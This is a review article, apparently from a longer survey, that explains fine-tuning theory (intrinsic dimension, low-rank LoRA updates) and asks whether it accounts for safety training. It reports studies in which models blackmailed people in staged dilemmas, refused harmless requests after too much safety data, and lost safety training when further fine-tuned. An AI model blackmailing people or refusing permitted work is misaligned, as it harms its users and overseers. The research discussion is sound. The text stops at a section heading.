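# Why small fine-tuning updates generalise: intrinsic dimension, low rank and the tangent kernel, and whether they explain safety training

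## Fine-tuning and the kinds of generalisation

Fine-tuning is the further training of a trained neural network on a relatively small set of examples. Developers of large language models use it to turn a system that continues text into one that answers questions, and to teach it safety behaviour such as refusing to help build a weapon. A model with billions of adjustable numbers can learn from a few hundred or a few thousand examples and still do well on new ones. Several theories attribute this to how little fine-tuning changes the model. It is a separate question whether a small change also gives any reason to trust safety training in situations it did not cover. The two questions are easy to confuse because both are about "generalisation".

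### How a language model gets its behaviour

A language model takes text and returns a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Its weights, or parameters, are the numbers that determine those probabilities. Training adjusts the weights by gradient descent, which computes how the loss, a measure of error, would change with each weight, then moves all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

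Pre-training does this by having the model predict the next token across an enormous body of text. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, document the process for a fully open family of models with 7 and 32 billion weights, trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens at this stage. The result is a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, prompts the base version of Llama 3.1 405B with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model completes the sentence with George W. Bush, then continues with the governor of Florida, a long list of dates and other fragments typical of web pages. Tülu 3 405B, which has been through the later stages of training, gives the name and the two terms of office, then stops.

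Supervised fine-tuning keeps the next-token loss and changes the data. As *OLMo-Detect* (2026) defines it, the training set is now a collection of prompts with responses. For a prompt $x$ and a response made of tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$, the loss is

$$-\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights, so each step makes one particular written answer more probable. A safety example is simply a harmful request paired with a refusal.

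Preference tuning uses comparisons between whole responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people's choices between responses train a separate reward model to score new ones. Further training then adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. Direct preference optimisation skips the reward model and trains the language model on the pairs of chosen and rejected responses.

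Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards replaces the learned reward model with a fixed rule, such as checking whether a mathematical answer matches the known one or whether a program passes its tests. The model writes its own attempts, and the rule only scores them.

All of these methods start from weights $\theta_0$ and end at weights $\theta_1$. The theories are about the difference $\theta_1 - \theta_0$, called the update. Producing it usually takes modest effort compared with pre-training. Ettinger and colleagues spent roughly 56 days on their 32-billion-weight reasoning model, about 47 of them on the base model and nine on everything after. Lambert estimates that the reinforcement learning behind DeepSeek R1, a well-known reasoning model, used about 5% of the total computation, but that share is rising. He describes post-training as drawing out what the base model can already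 do, but expects this description to hold in future only for light recipes. Fine-tuning therefore doesn't guarantee a small update, and the size has to be measured in each case.

### Too many weights, too few examples

Classical learning theory gives a reason to expect all this to fail. One of its central quantities is the VC dimension, the largest number of data points that a class of models can fit under every possible assignment of yes-or-no labels. In the standard example, given in the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a straight line can separate three suitably placed points in a plane however they are labelled, but no set of four points can be separated under every labelling. In general, a linear model on $d$ inputs has VC dimension $d+1$. According to the theory, with $n$ training examples and VC dimension $v$, the difference between error on new data and error on the training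 data is at most on the order of $\sqrt{v/n}$.

In *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020) fine-tuned RoBERTa-Large, which has about 355 million weights, on roughly 3,700 examples to judge whether two sentences are paraphrases. With the number of weights as a rough stand-in for $v$, the formula gives a bound of about 310. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so this bound guarantees nothing. In *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2023) consider a more extreme case, asking why a model with $10^8$ or more weights does not overfit when it trains on a couple of dozen examples.

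The larger Olmo 3 model was pre-trained on well over a hundred tokens of text per weight, but fine-tuning it on 1,000 examples leaves 32 million weights per example. There are fewer weights per token, since one response holds many tokens, but still a great many.

Experiments on image classifiers had already shown that the number of weights cannot by itself explain generalisation. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained networks on a standard set of small pictures in ten classes, once with the true labels and once with random ones. A network with about 1.65 million weights reached 100% accuracy on its training pictures both times. On new pictures, it scored 85.75% after training on the true labels and 9.78%, no better than guessing, after training on the random ones. Both runs used the same network and optimiser settings,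 so no measure that depends only on those can explain why the gap between training and test accuracy was 14 points in one run and 90 in the other.

The same experiment disposes of a subtler classical measure, Rademacher complexity, which averages over random labels $\sigma_i = \pm 1$ the best agreement that any model $h$ in the class can reach:

$$\hat{\mathfrak{R}}_n = \mathbb{E}_\sigma\left[\sup_h \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \sigma_i h(x_i)\right].$$

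For networks that can fit random labels this is close to 1, its largest possible value, and the bounds built on it say nothing.

Wilson (2025) argues in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* that generalisation depends on which solutions training favours among those that fit the data. Wilson illustrates this with a 15th-order polynomial with a penalty that grows with the order of each term. It can fit complicated data, but given points on a straight line it returns a straight line, because the higher terms would increase the penalty without improving the fit. In Wilson's tests it did as well as or better than both a plain quadratic and an unpenalised 15th-order polynomial, whatever the size of the data set. On this view, having many weights does not harm generalisation as long as something steers training towards simple solutions.

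In fine-tuning, the obvious candidate is the pre-trained starting point, but that does not explain how it steers training. In *A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-random Initialization*, Sun and Raskutti (2026) still call the theory an open question, and ask in particular why two to five passes over the data are usually enough.

There are three families of theory about why small fine-tuning updates generalise. The first, based on intrinsic dimension, is that pre-training leaves so little to learn that training a small number of free parameters works nearly as well as training all the weights. The second is that the update has little room to memorise because it is simple, either in having low rank (few independent directions in each weight matrix) or in taking few bits to store. The third, based on the tangent kernel, is that fine-tuning changes the model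 so little that it behaves like a linear model on features inherited from pre-training.

### Four questions under one word

Suppose a developer takes a model that can already hold a conversation and fine-tunes it on 1,000 harmful requests in English, each paired with a refusal. The developer then reports that the refusals "generalise". The developer could be answering any of four questions.

It could be about sample efficiency, meaning how many examples the model needed. Perhaps 100 refusals would have worked as well. The figure of 1,000 is in line with published practice. *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (2023) compared models tuned with 0, 500 and 2,000 added safety examples, and found that the additions reduced harmful answers without reducing general ability. *Think Before Refusal* (2025) used 2,000 tuning examples, only 200 of which were harmful requests. Small tuning sets are also used outside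 safety training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that researchers have tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples written by stronger models. However, Lambert warns that a few thousand examples can change a model substantially and raise its scores on a narrow set of chat evaluations without doing the same for harder skills.

Or the report could be about the generalisation gap, the difference between performance on the training examples and on new ones from the same source. Formally, if the examples $x_1, \dots, x_n$ come independently from a source $D$ and $\ell$ measures the error on each, the gap is

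$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}[\ell(x)] - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \ell(x_i).$$

If the model refuses 990 of its 1,000 training requests and 970 of 1,000 fresh ones from the same collection, the estimated gap is two percentage points. Most theorems bound this gap, which would be zero even for a model that complied with every request, old and new. The training and fresh requests also both come from $D$, so a small gap on English requests is not evidence of how the model handles French ones.

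A safety engineer will usually care more about which behaviour the model has learned. Many policies fit the 1,000 examples, such as refusing all harmful requests, refusing them only in English, or refusing any request that contains certain alarming words. The training set contains no harmless requests, so a model that refuses everything fits it perfectly and does just as well on new requests from the same source. Adding harmless requests would expose this failure but not most of the others.

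These outcomes also occur in practice. *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* found that too much safety data led models to refuse harmless requests. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) attributes this kind of error to harmless features that are close to the harmful training examples. For example, the words "inject", "drop" and "execute" are suspicious in a safety data set but ordinary in database programming.

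*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compares fine-tuning data sets that all show an assistant behaving well, and finds that what the model learned depended far more on their content than on their size. The researchers, at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, wanted to stop a model from taking unethical shortcuts, such as blackmail, when it acted on its own in staged dilemmas. Training it on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant declined very similar temptations reduced the rate of misconduct only from 22% to 15%. Transcripts in which the assistant also reasoned about its values reduced the rate to about 3%, and a larger set of that kind, some 85 million tokens, reduced it to about 1%. A different set of just 3 million tokens, in which the user faces the dilemma and the assistant only gives advice, did equally well. Although its examples look much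 less like the test, the model trained on this set also did best on a broader assessment of conduct.

The remaining question is persistence, meaning whether the behaviour survives later training. The developer's customer might tune the refusing model on 1,000 harmless help-desk conversations and would want the refusals intact afterwards. A malicious user might tune it on 1,000 harmful answers. The *International AI Safety Report* lists the undoing of earlier safety training as a known risk for models with open weights, which anyone can download. Success on the original test does not show that the behaviour will persist, because the model is tested before the later training.

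Here the early evidence is mixed. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that training on documents about misaligned AI during midtraining, a stage between pre-training and fine-tuning, made a model behave worse in settings close to those documents. The effect tended to disappear after training in reasoning and did not carry over to more realistic evaluations. Kutasov and colleagues trained on documents about good conduct and found that the gains lasted through later reinforcement learning. The two studies used different models and documents, so their results do not contradict each other, but together they rule out a simple rule that models always keep, or always lose, what they learn early.

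### What an explanation of safety behaviour would have to predict

A theory can explain sample efficiency and the generalisation gap well without explaining how a model behaves on inputs from other sources or whether that behaviour persists under further training. To explain why the refusing model is safe, and not only why it needed so few examples, a theory would have to use the base model, the 1,000 examples and the training method to predict the model's behaviour on inputs such as the same requests in French, a harmful task spread over several steps of tool use, and a harmless question about how to kill a process on a computer. It would also have to rank training sets like those of Kutasov and colleagues correctly before anyone ran the evaluation. To explain persistence, it would have to predict how much further training, and of what kind, removes the refusals.

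The random-label experiment suggests a way to test candidate explanations. Zhang and colleagues held the network fixed and varied the labels. We can do the same with the refusing model by keeping its 1,000 requests and replacing every refusal with a helpful answer. Fine-tuning may well succeed both times, with updates of similar size. If so, a bound that depends only on the size of the update and the number of examples gives both models the same guarantee. Each will respond to new requests from the same source roughly as it did in training, which for the second model means helping with harmful requests.

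The tangent kernel at least has a more suitable form, because it assigns a number to any pair of inputs, such as an English request and its French translation, and so predicts how much training on one changes the response to the other. This prediction holds only if the tuned model stays close to linear.

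## Intrinsic dimension: how few parameters a task needs

Fine-tuning can change every weight in a model, but the changes need not be independent. The intrinsic dimension of a task is roughly how many numbers training must be able to adjust independently for the model to do the task well. Li, Farkhoor and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*, proposed a way to measure it for networks trained from scratch, and Aghajanyan and colleagues applied the method to language models. The term also has an unrelated use for a model's activations, the intermediate values it computes from a text. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (2025) reports intrinsic dimensions of 5 to 38 in this second sense.

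### Measuring it with random slices

Li and colleagues begin with a toy problem that needs no neural network. There are 1,000 numbers to choose. The first hundred must sum to 1, the second hundred to 2, and so on up to 10. Ten constraints on 1,000 numbers leave 990 directions in which a solution can move and still be a solution. In general, if the solutions form a set of dimension $s$ inside a space of dimension $D$, the intrinsic dimension is

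$$d_{\text{int}} = D - s,$$

which here is 10.

Nobody can work out $s$ for a neural network by algebra, but random slices give an estimate. In three-dimensional space two random lines almost never meet, while a random line nearly always meets a plane. Likewise, a random flat slice of $d$ dimensions almost surely misses a flat solution set if $d$ is below $D - s$, and almost surely hits it otherwise. The solutions of a real network do not form a flat set, so Li and colleagues look for the threshold by trial:

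1. Fix the starting weights $\theta_0$.
2. Choose a dimension $d$, draw a random matrix $P$ with $D$ rows and $d$ columns, scale each column to length 1, and fix $P$ as well.
3. Write the network's weights as $\theta = \theta_0 + Pz$, where $z$ is a list of $d$ numbers that all start at zero.
4. Train $z$ alone by gradient descent.
5. Compare the result with ordinary training. If it falls short of 90% of the full score, raise $d$ and start again.

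$d_{90}$ is the smallest $d$ that reaches 90% of the score from ordinary training. If ordinary training reaches 85% accuracy, for instance, the cutoff is $0.9 \times 85\% = 76.5\%$. Li and colleagues also tried requiring the full score, but the resulting $d$ varied widely. It was close to $D$ when the ordinary network was very well tuned, and dropped sharply when the restriction happened to improve the score slightly.

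Fine-tuning can change every weight in the network even when $d_{90}$ is low. With a dense random $P$, even $d = 1$ changes them all, in proportions that $P$ fixes. The change to each weight matrix generally has full rank, and it can be large because nothing limits the entries of $z$. The number of dimensions needed depends on the solution's direction from the starting point as well as its distance. In *Predicting When Random Low-Dimensional Reparameterizations Train Neural Networks*, Cheng, Eslamian and colleagues (2026) varied the direction in artificial problems while keeping the distance fixed, and the number of dimensions needed changed by a factor of up to 37.

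On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, Li and colleagues measured a $d_{90}$ of about 750 for a network with 199,210 weights. When they changed the network's depth and width, the number of weights varied by a factor of 24 but $d_{90}$ by a factor of only 1.33, so most of the extra weights just added redundancy. Reinforcement learning tasks had low values too: 4 for balancing a pole, 700 for making a simulated humanoid walk, and 6,000 for playing the video game Pong from the screen image.

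They also repeated the random-label experiment of Zhang and colleagues. When they shuffled the labels on 50,000 digits, a network whose $d_{90}$ on the true labels was 750 needed 190,000 dimensions, or 3.8 per label, to reach the cutoff on its training data. Here intrinsic dimension separates learning a pattern from memorising noise, which the classical measures could not do.

### Language models in a few hundred dimensions

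To apply this to fine-tuning, Aghajanyan and colleagues took the pre-trained weights as $\theta_0$. The obstacle was the size of $P$. For RoBERTa-Large and $d = 1{,}000$, a dense matrix would have filled 1.42 terabytes of memory. They used the Fastfood transform instead, which replaces the dense matrix with a product,

$$M = HG\Pi HB,$$

where $B$ flips signs at random, $\Pi$ shuffles, $G$ rescales by random amounts, and $H$ is a fixed matrix that mixes all the coordinates together. A computer can apply these operations quickly without ever storing $M$.

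They also tried a layer-aware variant. In a model with $m$ layers, it spends $m$ of the $d$ numbers on a scale $\lambda_i$ for each layer $i$, and leaves $d - m$ for $z$:

$$\theta_i = \theta_{0,i} + \lambda_i\,(Pz)_i.$$

Training can then concentrate the change in the layers where it is most useful. For each model and task, they ran 100 trainings with $d$ between 10 and 10,000, trying four learning rates each time. The $d$ trainable parameters also had to cover the small output layer that fine-tuning adds for classification.

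The table gives $d_{90}$ for two families of models from 2018 and 2019. MRPC is the paraphrase task, with roughly 3,700 examples. In QQP, which has about 363,000 examples, the model judges whether two questions mean the same thing.

| Model | MRPC, layer-aware | MRPC, plain | QQP, layer-aware | QQP, plain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | 1,608 | 1,861 | 8,030 | 9,295 |
| BERT-Large | 1,037 | 2,493 | 1,200 | 1,389 |
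| RoBERTa-Base | 896 | 1,000 | 896 | 1,389 |
| RoBERTa-Large | 207 | 322 | 774 | 774 |

Ordinary fine-tuning of RoBERTa-Large on MRPC adjusts nearly 100,000 weights per training example, while the restricted version has about 18 examples for each of its 207 free parameters. Replacing 355 million with 207 in the rough classical formula would reduce the bound from a useless 310 to about 0.24, but justifying that substitution requires a theorem (see "Description length and the guarantees it gives").

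To find out why the numbers were so low, Aghajanyan and colleagues pre-trained a RoBERTa-Base from scratch for 200,000 updates and measured $d_{90}$ on six tasks every 10,000 updates. $d_{90}$ fell throughout pre-training, even though the model never saw the tasks during that stage. Easy tasks, such as telling whether a Yelp review is positive, had lower values than ANLI, a hard test of whether one sentence follows from another.

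Larger models also tended to have lower intrinsic dimensions. This evidence is weaker because it compares existing models that differ in pre-training as well as size. The trend also has an exception in the table, where BERT-Large needed more dimensions than BERT-Base for MRPC with the plain projection.

There is a geometric reason why a better starting point should help, which Larsen, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *How many degrees of freedom do we need to train deep networks*, worked out. Imagine looking out from the starting weights at the set of good solutions. The more of the view the set fills, the more easily a random slice will hit it. If $w$ is the Gaussian width of the set as seen from there, a measure of how much of the view it fills, the threshold is approximately

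$$d^* = D - w^2.$$

Starting closer to the set lowers the threshold because the set then spans a wider angle from the starting point, while requiring a lower loss shrinks the set and raises the threshold.

Larsen and colleagues checked this on small image networks by training all the weights for up to 16 steps before restricting training to a random slice. The more of these early steps they ran, the fewer dimensions they needed afterwards to reach high target accuracies. But the early steps used data from the same task. RoBERTa was pre-trained to predict hidden words, and the geometry does not explain why that should bring a model close to a good paraphrase detector.

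### Thirteen parameters

The most extreme results so far come from reinforcement learning. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, wanted to train far fewer numbers than LoRA, the usual economical method, which at its smallest setting still trains about 3 million in a model of 8 billion weights. Their method, TinyLoRA, adds to each weight matrix $W$ the change

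$$\Delta = U\Sigma R V^\top, \qquad R = v_1 P_1 + v_2 P_2 + \dots + v_u P_u.$$

Here $U$, $\Sigma$ and $V$ come from the singular value decomposition of $W$, which splits a matrix into directions and ranks them by strength. TinyLoRA keeps only the strongest $r$ directions, two in the main experiments, and leaves them fixed. The $P_i$ are fixed random $r \times r$ matrices. Training adjusts only the $u$ numbers $v_1, \dots, v_u$. Many weight matrices can share these numbers, so the whole model can have as few as one trained parameter.

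Li and colleagues used a random projection, which does not depend on what the model has learned, whereas TinyLoRA works along the strongest directions of the pre-trained matrices. Its parameter counts are therefore not values of $d_{90}$, though they also bear on how many free parameters are enough.

Morris and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a chat model with 7.6 billion weights, on the 7,500 word problems of GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark. The model tried each problem four times per pass and was rewarded for matching the correct answer exactly. Accuracy rose from 76% to 91% with 13 trained parameters (26 bytes in total) and to 95% with 120. Supervised fine-tuning on written solutions reached only 83% with 13 parameters and 84% with 120. Morris and colleagues attribute the difference to how much information each kind of training requires the model to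 absorb, which is an argument about description length.

They then trained on 8,523 harder problems and tested on six benchmarks, from GSM8K up to competition mathematics. The table shows average accuracy in percent, with the number of trained parameters in brackets.

| Starting model | Before training | Very small update | Small update | All weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 32.7 | 37.1 (16) | 45.0 (252) | 48.0 |
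| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 40.3 | 50.1 (13) | 53.2 (196) | 55.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 37.2 | 43.7 (196) | 52.8 (392) | 59.5 |

For the 7B chat model, training just 13 parameters gives about two thirds of the gain from training all the weights, and training 196 gives 87%. But for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which is the same size but had different earlier training, training 196 parameters gives only 29% of the gain.

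Larger Qwen2.5 chat models needed fewer trained parameters in total, not just a smaller share of their weights, to come within 5% of their best score. Morris and colleagues suggest that models with trillions of weights may be trainable for many tasks with a handful of parameters, but they are extrapolating from one model family and one subject. Llama models needed about ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models for the same performance, and barely improved with fewer than five.

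### How firm the numbers are

Every measured intrinsic dimension is an upper bound. A successful run shows that $d$ dimensions are enough, but a failed run may only mean that the optimiser missed a solution or that a better slice would have contained one. Aghajanyan and colleagues call their estimates crude for this reason and expect the true values to be much lower.

Cheng and colleagues measured how much the intrinsic dimension depends on the choice of projection, optimiser and tolerance. They used a slightly different threshold, the dimension at which half of the runs bring the training loss to within 0.05 of the fully trained model's. For a very small pre-trained language model on a sentiment task, one type of random projection needed 1,792 dimensions and another needed 2,560. On a small image network, switching optimisers raised the number by a factor of 1.6 to 2. Varying the loss tolerance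 from 0.01 to 0.20 changed it by a factor of 1.3 to 2.6.

None of this would raise an estimate from hundreds of dimensions to millions. The comparison with the fully trained model is less reliable, because it depends on how that model was trained. An image network with 11 million weights seemed to need about 6,000 dimensions, but when Cheng and colleagues trained the full network with a better-matched procedure, its loss fell so far that no number of dimensions in their original range could match it.

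There is also direct evidence that an update can be too small. In *Evaluating Parameter Efficient Methods for RLVR*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning on a 1.5-billion-weight model that had already learned to reason from a stronger model's solutions. Training all the weights raised its average score on six mathematics benchmarks from 40.5% to 44.9%. VeRA, which trains only scaling factors for fixed random matrices, raised it only to 40.7%. Yin and colleagues conclude that an update below some minimum size cannot support complex reasoning.

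That conclusion may be too strong. The main comparison used one learning rate for all methods, while Morris and colleagues tried seven for each update size. They did this because changing the number of trained parameters changes how far each step moves the model. Some of the difference could therefore come from tuning. It could also be that a model that already reasons well has fewer easy improvements left.

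### New skills and old ones

The 90% rule applies to the whole score, including whatever the model could do before training. On a two-way task with balanced classes, guessing scores 50%. With a full score of 85%, the cutoff is 76.5%, which requires 26.5 of the 35 points that training adds, or about three quarters.

The rule fails on GSM8K. In the comparison on harder mathematics, the 7B chat model scored 88.2% on GSM8K before training and 91.7% after training all the weights. The cutoff would be 82.5%, which the model already passes before this training, so $d_{90}$ is zero.

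Even the starting score is uncertain. Morris and colleagues give 76% for the untrained model in their main GSM8K experiment and 88.2% in a later comparison, a figure taken from earlier work. The developers' *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) gives 91.6%, slightly above what the model scored after TinyLoRA training with 13 parameters. Because prompts and grading differ between evaluations, the higher starting scores don't invalidate the 15-point gain that Morris and colleagues measured, but they suggest that much of it came from getting the model to show, under their conditions, what it could already do.

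Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, found this in a smaller Qwen model. Most of the directions they identified as strengthened by reinforcement learning in the model's activations related to layout, such as breaks between steps and the marks around mathematical expressions. Adding these directions to the activations of the model from before reinforcement learning raised the share of answers that were both correct and in the required format from 5.0% to 19.2%. Reinforcement learning had raised it to 17.5%. Accuracy changed much less when format was ignored.

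Du and colleagues identified 29 GSM8K problems that a related model answered wrongly before reinforcement learning and correctly after it. Before this training, the model solved each problem at least once in 64 attempts, with an average single-attempt success rate of 23.5%. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) similarly reports that a small adapter trained on 100 problems could reproduce the accuracy of models that had been through full reinforcement learning.

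Longer training can do more than this. When Du and colleagues trained for another 2,000 steps, accuracy regardless of format rose from 30.0% to 40.8%. So the evidence does not show that reinforcement learning only brings out existing skills, but the easiest gains seem to come largely from doing so. Morris and colleagues similarly explain their own result by suggesting that the knowledge is already in the weights and only the style has to change, for instance towards longer answers.

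Some of that knowledge may come from the benchmark itself. Morris and colleagues note that Qwen models may have been pre-trained on similar problems, which would help explain their lead over Llama. Qwen's developers did remove any training text that shared a sequence of at least 13 tokens with a test item, if that sequence made up at least 60% of the shorter of the two. This filter catches near-copies but can miss reworded questions, and it doesn't remove other problems of the same type.

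A $d_{90}$ of 207 therefore depends on both RoBERTa-Large and MRPC. It measures how much remains to be specified once the pre-trained model is given, which can be very little if the model already encodes most of what the task needs.

### Whether low dimension explains generalisation

Aghajanyan and colleagues compared successive checkpoints of the same pre-training run and found that a lower $d_{90}$ was associated with higher accuracy on new examples and a smaller gap between training and test accuracy. Longer pre-training gives a model better features, which could lower $d_{90}$ and raise accuracy without either causing the other.

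A more direct test is to hold the network and task fixed and vary the number of dimensions. Cheng and colleagues did this with an image network trained from scratch on 45,000 pictures. Training all the weights gave 98.9% accuracy on the training pictures and 89.95% on new ones. Restricting training to about a million dimensions, 9.4% of the total, gave 96.3% and 90.33%. The gap between training and new pictures shrank from 8.9 points to 6.0, mainly because the network fitted its training data less closely, as accuracy on new pictures rose by only 0.4 points. Results with more dimensions showed no steady trend.

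The existence of a solution with 207 free numbers also doesn't show that ordinary fine-tuning, which trains all 355 million weights, finds that solution or one equally simple. Aghajanyan and colleagues acknowledge this and restrict their theorem to models trained inside the small slice. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) meets this condition by training with TinyLoRA from the start.

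A low $d_{90}$ also doesn't imply that there is only one solution. Two random slices of a few hundred dimensions, in a space of hundreds of millions, almost surely share only the starting weights. If both contain a model that reaches the cutoff, the two models have different weights. Suppose the developer with 1,000 English refusals fine-tuned the same model in two such slices. Both versions could refuse new English requests equally well, but one might still answer the same requests when they are written in French.

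## Low-rank updates: what LoRA restricts and what it does not

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) limits the number of independent directions in the change to each weight matrix. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2024) recounts that the low intrinsic dimensions measured by Aghajanyan and colleagues led LoRA's inventors to suppose that good low-rank updates also exist. LoRA often works, so such updates evidently exist for many tasks. As with intrinsic dimension, this does not show whether ordinary fine-tuning finds such an update by itself.

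### Counting the parameters

A weight matrix $W$ with $m$ rows and $n$ columns turns a list of $n$ numbers into a list of $m$ numbers. LoRA freezes $W$ and replaces it in the model with

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA,$$

where $B$ has $m$ rows and $r$ columns, and $A$ has $r$ rows and $n$ columns. Training adjusts only $A$ and $B$, which together form the adapter. $A$ starts with random entries and $B$ with zeros, so the model is unchanged at first. The constant $\alpha$ sets the scale of the update, and the product $BA$ has rank at most $r$.

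For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, full fine-tuning trains 16.8 million parameters and LoRA trains $r(m+n) = 8{,}192\,r$. At rank 1 that is 8,192 parameters, 2,048 times fewer than full fine-tuning. The difference shrinks as the rank grows and disappears at rank 2,048, where $A$ and $B$ together have as many parameters as $W$.

At rank 1, $B$ is a single column $b$ and $A$ is a single row $a^\top$. For an input $x$, the adapter adds $\alpha\, b\,(a^\top x)$ to the output. This is always a multiple of the fixed direction $b$, and its size depends on a single feature of the input, $a^\top x$. LoRA imposes no other restriction. All 16.8 million weights can still change, because the change to the weight in row $i$ and column $j$ is proportional to $b_i a_j$. The changes can also be of any size.

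Low rank also differs from low intrinsic dimension. A rank-1 adapter on every weight matrix of Llama-3.1-8B has about 3 million trainable parameters, more than ten thousand times the $d_{90}$ of 207 for RoBERTa-Large on the paraphrase task. Conversely, an update that adds the same number $c$ to every diagonal entry of a matrix has only one trainable parameter but the highest possible rank.

| Change to a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix | Free parameters | Weights changed | Rank |
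|---|---|---|---|
| Add $c$ to the diagonal | 1 | 4,096 | 4,096 |
| LoRA, rank 1 | 8,192 | up to 16.8 million | 1 |
| LoRA, rank 16 | 131,072 | up to 16.8 million | up to 16 |
| Full fine-tuning | 16.8 million | up to 16.8 million | up to 4,096 |

### When LoRA matches full fine-tuning

The broadest comparison is *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), by John Schulman and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines. They fine-tuned Llama 3 and Qwen3 models using LoRA ranks from 1 to 512 and compared the results with full fine-tuning, trying a range of learning rates for every setting. The best learning rate for LoRA was about ten times the best one for full fine-tuning, so comparing the two at the same rate puts one of them at a disadvantage.

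For supervised fine-tuning, Thinking Machines made one pass over a large collection of instructions with responses, and another over part of a collection of worked reasoning. High-rank LoRA and full fine-tuning had similar learning curves, with the loss falling in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps. Lower-rank adapters followed the same curve at first, then learned more slowly, and this slowdown came sooner at lower ranks. Thinking Machines interpret it as the adapter running out of capacity. A low-rank adapter can therefore match full fine-tuning on a small data set and fall behind on a larger one.

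LoRA's performance also depends on which matrices have adapters. A language model's attention matrices control how information moves between tokens, while its MLP matrices process each token separately and hold most of the weights. Rank-256 adapters on the attention matrices alone did worse than rank-128 adapters on the MLP matrices alone, although each set had about a quarter of a billion trainable parameters. Adding attention adapters to the MLP adapters did not help. So neither the rank nor the number of parameters is enough to predict how well an adapter learns.

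In reinforcement learning on two sets of mathematics problems, even rank-1 adapters on the base version of Llama-3.1-8B reached the same peak accuracy as full fine-tuning, within the noise. On a larger and harder set, a Qwen3 base model with 8 billion weights learned in almost the same way with adapters of every rank tested as with full fine-tuning.

Thinking Machines had expected this because the rewards carry so little information. The usual algorithms learn from a single score at the end of each attempt, which for a right-or-wrong answer is at most one bit. One of the experiments used about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each, so the rewards provided at most 320,000 bits, and the rank-1 adapter had 3 million parameters to store them. TinyLoRA's results with 13 parameters suggest that the useful information can be far below this limit.

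Two groups have reproduced parts of this. Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*, a guide based on the original, reports that a rank-1 adapter on a 3-billion-weight model matched the training reward curve of full fine-tuning over 500 steps. That comparison did not cover performance on new problems. mlsquare's *Reproducing LoRA without Regret* reports that LoRA matched full fine-tuning on a 4-billion-weight model when there was little data, in both supervised and reinforcement learning.

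The restriction can also help a model keep unrelated abilities during further training. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024) measured this with general benchmarks. After training on 20 billion tokens of code, a fully fine-tuned model scored 54.5% and a rank-256 LoRA model scored 61.7%. After training on mathematical text, the fully fine-tuned model scored 61.3% and the LoRA model 61.6%. How much LoRA protects a model therefore depends on the new data as well as on the rank.

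### Higher ranks that fail to learn

A higher rank gives the optimiser more choice, but it can also sharply reduce accuracy. In *Structure Over Scale*, Kazakov and Javat (2026) trained the same Qwen3 base model at different ranks with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method that scores each attempt relative to others on the same problem. Training used each of 5,399 hard mathematics problems once. With a batch size of 64 samples per training step, accuracy was 79.3% at rank 1 and 73.1% at rank 64, but only 4.7% at rank 128. The table shows accuracy in percent for different ranks and batch sizes.

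| LoRA rank | Batch 64 (674 steps) | Batch 128 (337 steps) | Batch 256 (168 steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 78.1 | 64.0 | 20.3 |
| 64 | 73.1 | 8.7 | 6.0 |
| 128 | 4.7 | 4.1 | 3.3 |
| 256 | 2.3 | 3.2 | 3.5 |

Larger batches mean fewer steps in a single pass, which explains some of the decline from left to right. At the largest batch size, the rank-8 model was still improving when training ended, but the higher-rank models never started to learn. A run with a different random seed gave nearly the same results for ranks 64 and 256.

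A rank-128 adapter can represent every rank-1 update by setting its other 127 columns to zero, so a lack of good solutions cannot explain the collapse. The optimiser did not reach a solution that the adapter could represent.

Thinking Machines saw no such collapse at rank 128 with the same base model. They chose the best learning rate for each rank and kept it constant during training. Kazakov and Javat used the same learning rate and schedule for all ranks, and every method failed in their main setup when the learning rate was constant. They acknowledge that tuning each rank separately could move the boundary. Their result is therefore evidence that high-rank LoRA is fragile under some training recipes, not that high-rank updates are inherently bad.

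Updates spread over many directions can work well. The same experiments included DoRA and QuanTA, two other adapters that train less than 0.6% as many parameters as full fine-tuning but spread the change over far more directions than LoRA. DoRA averaged 74.4% over three seeds, QuanTA 75.1% and full fine-tuning 73.2%. The standard deviations were 8 to 11 points, so these scores are indistinguishable.

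Low rank may still help by limiting how far fine-tuning changes the model's outputs. In *Connecting Low-Rank Adapters and Policy Stability in GRPO Fine-Tuning*, Rottman, Tonin and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1 to 3 billion weights and found that the higher the LoRA rank, the further the output probabilities moved from those of the starting model. They also prove an upper bound that grows with rank, but only for a single-layer network, and they describe the work as exploratory.

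### Marks that LoRA leaves on the weights
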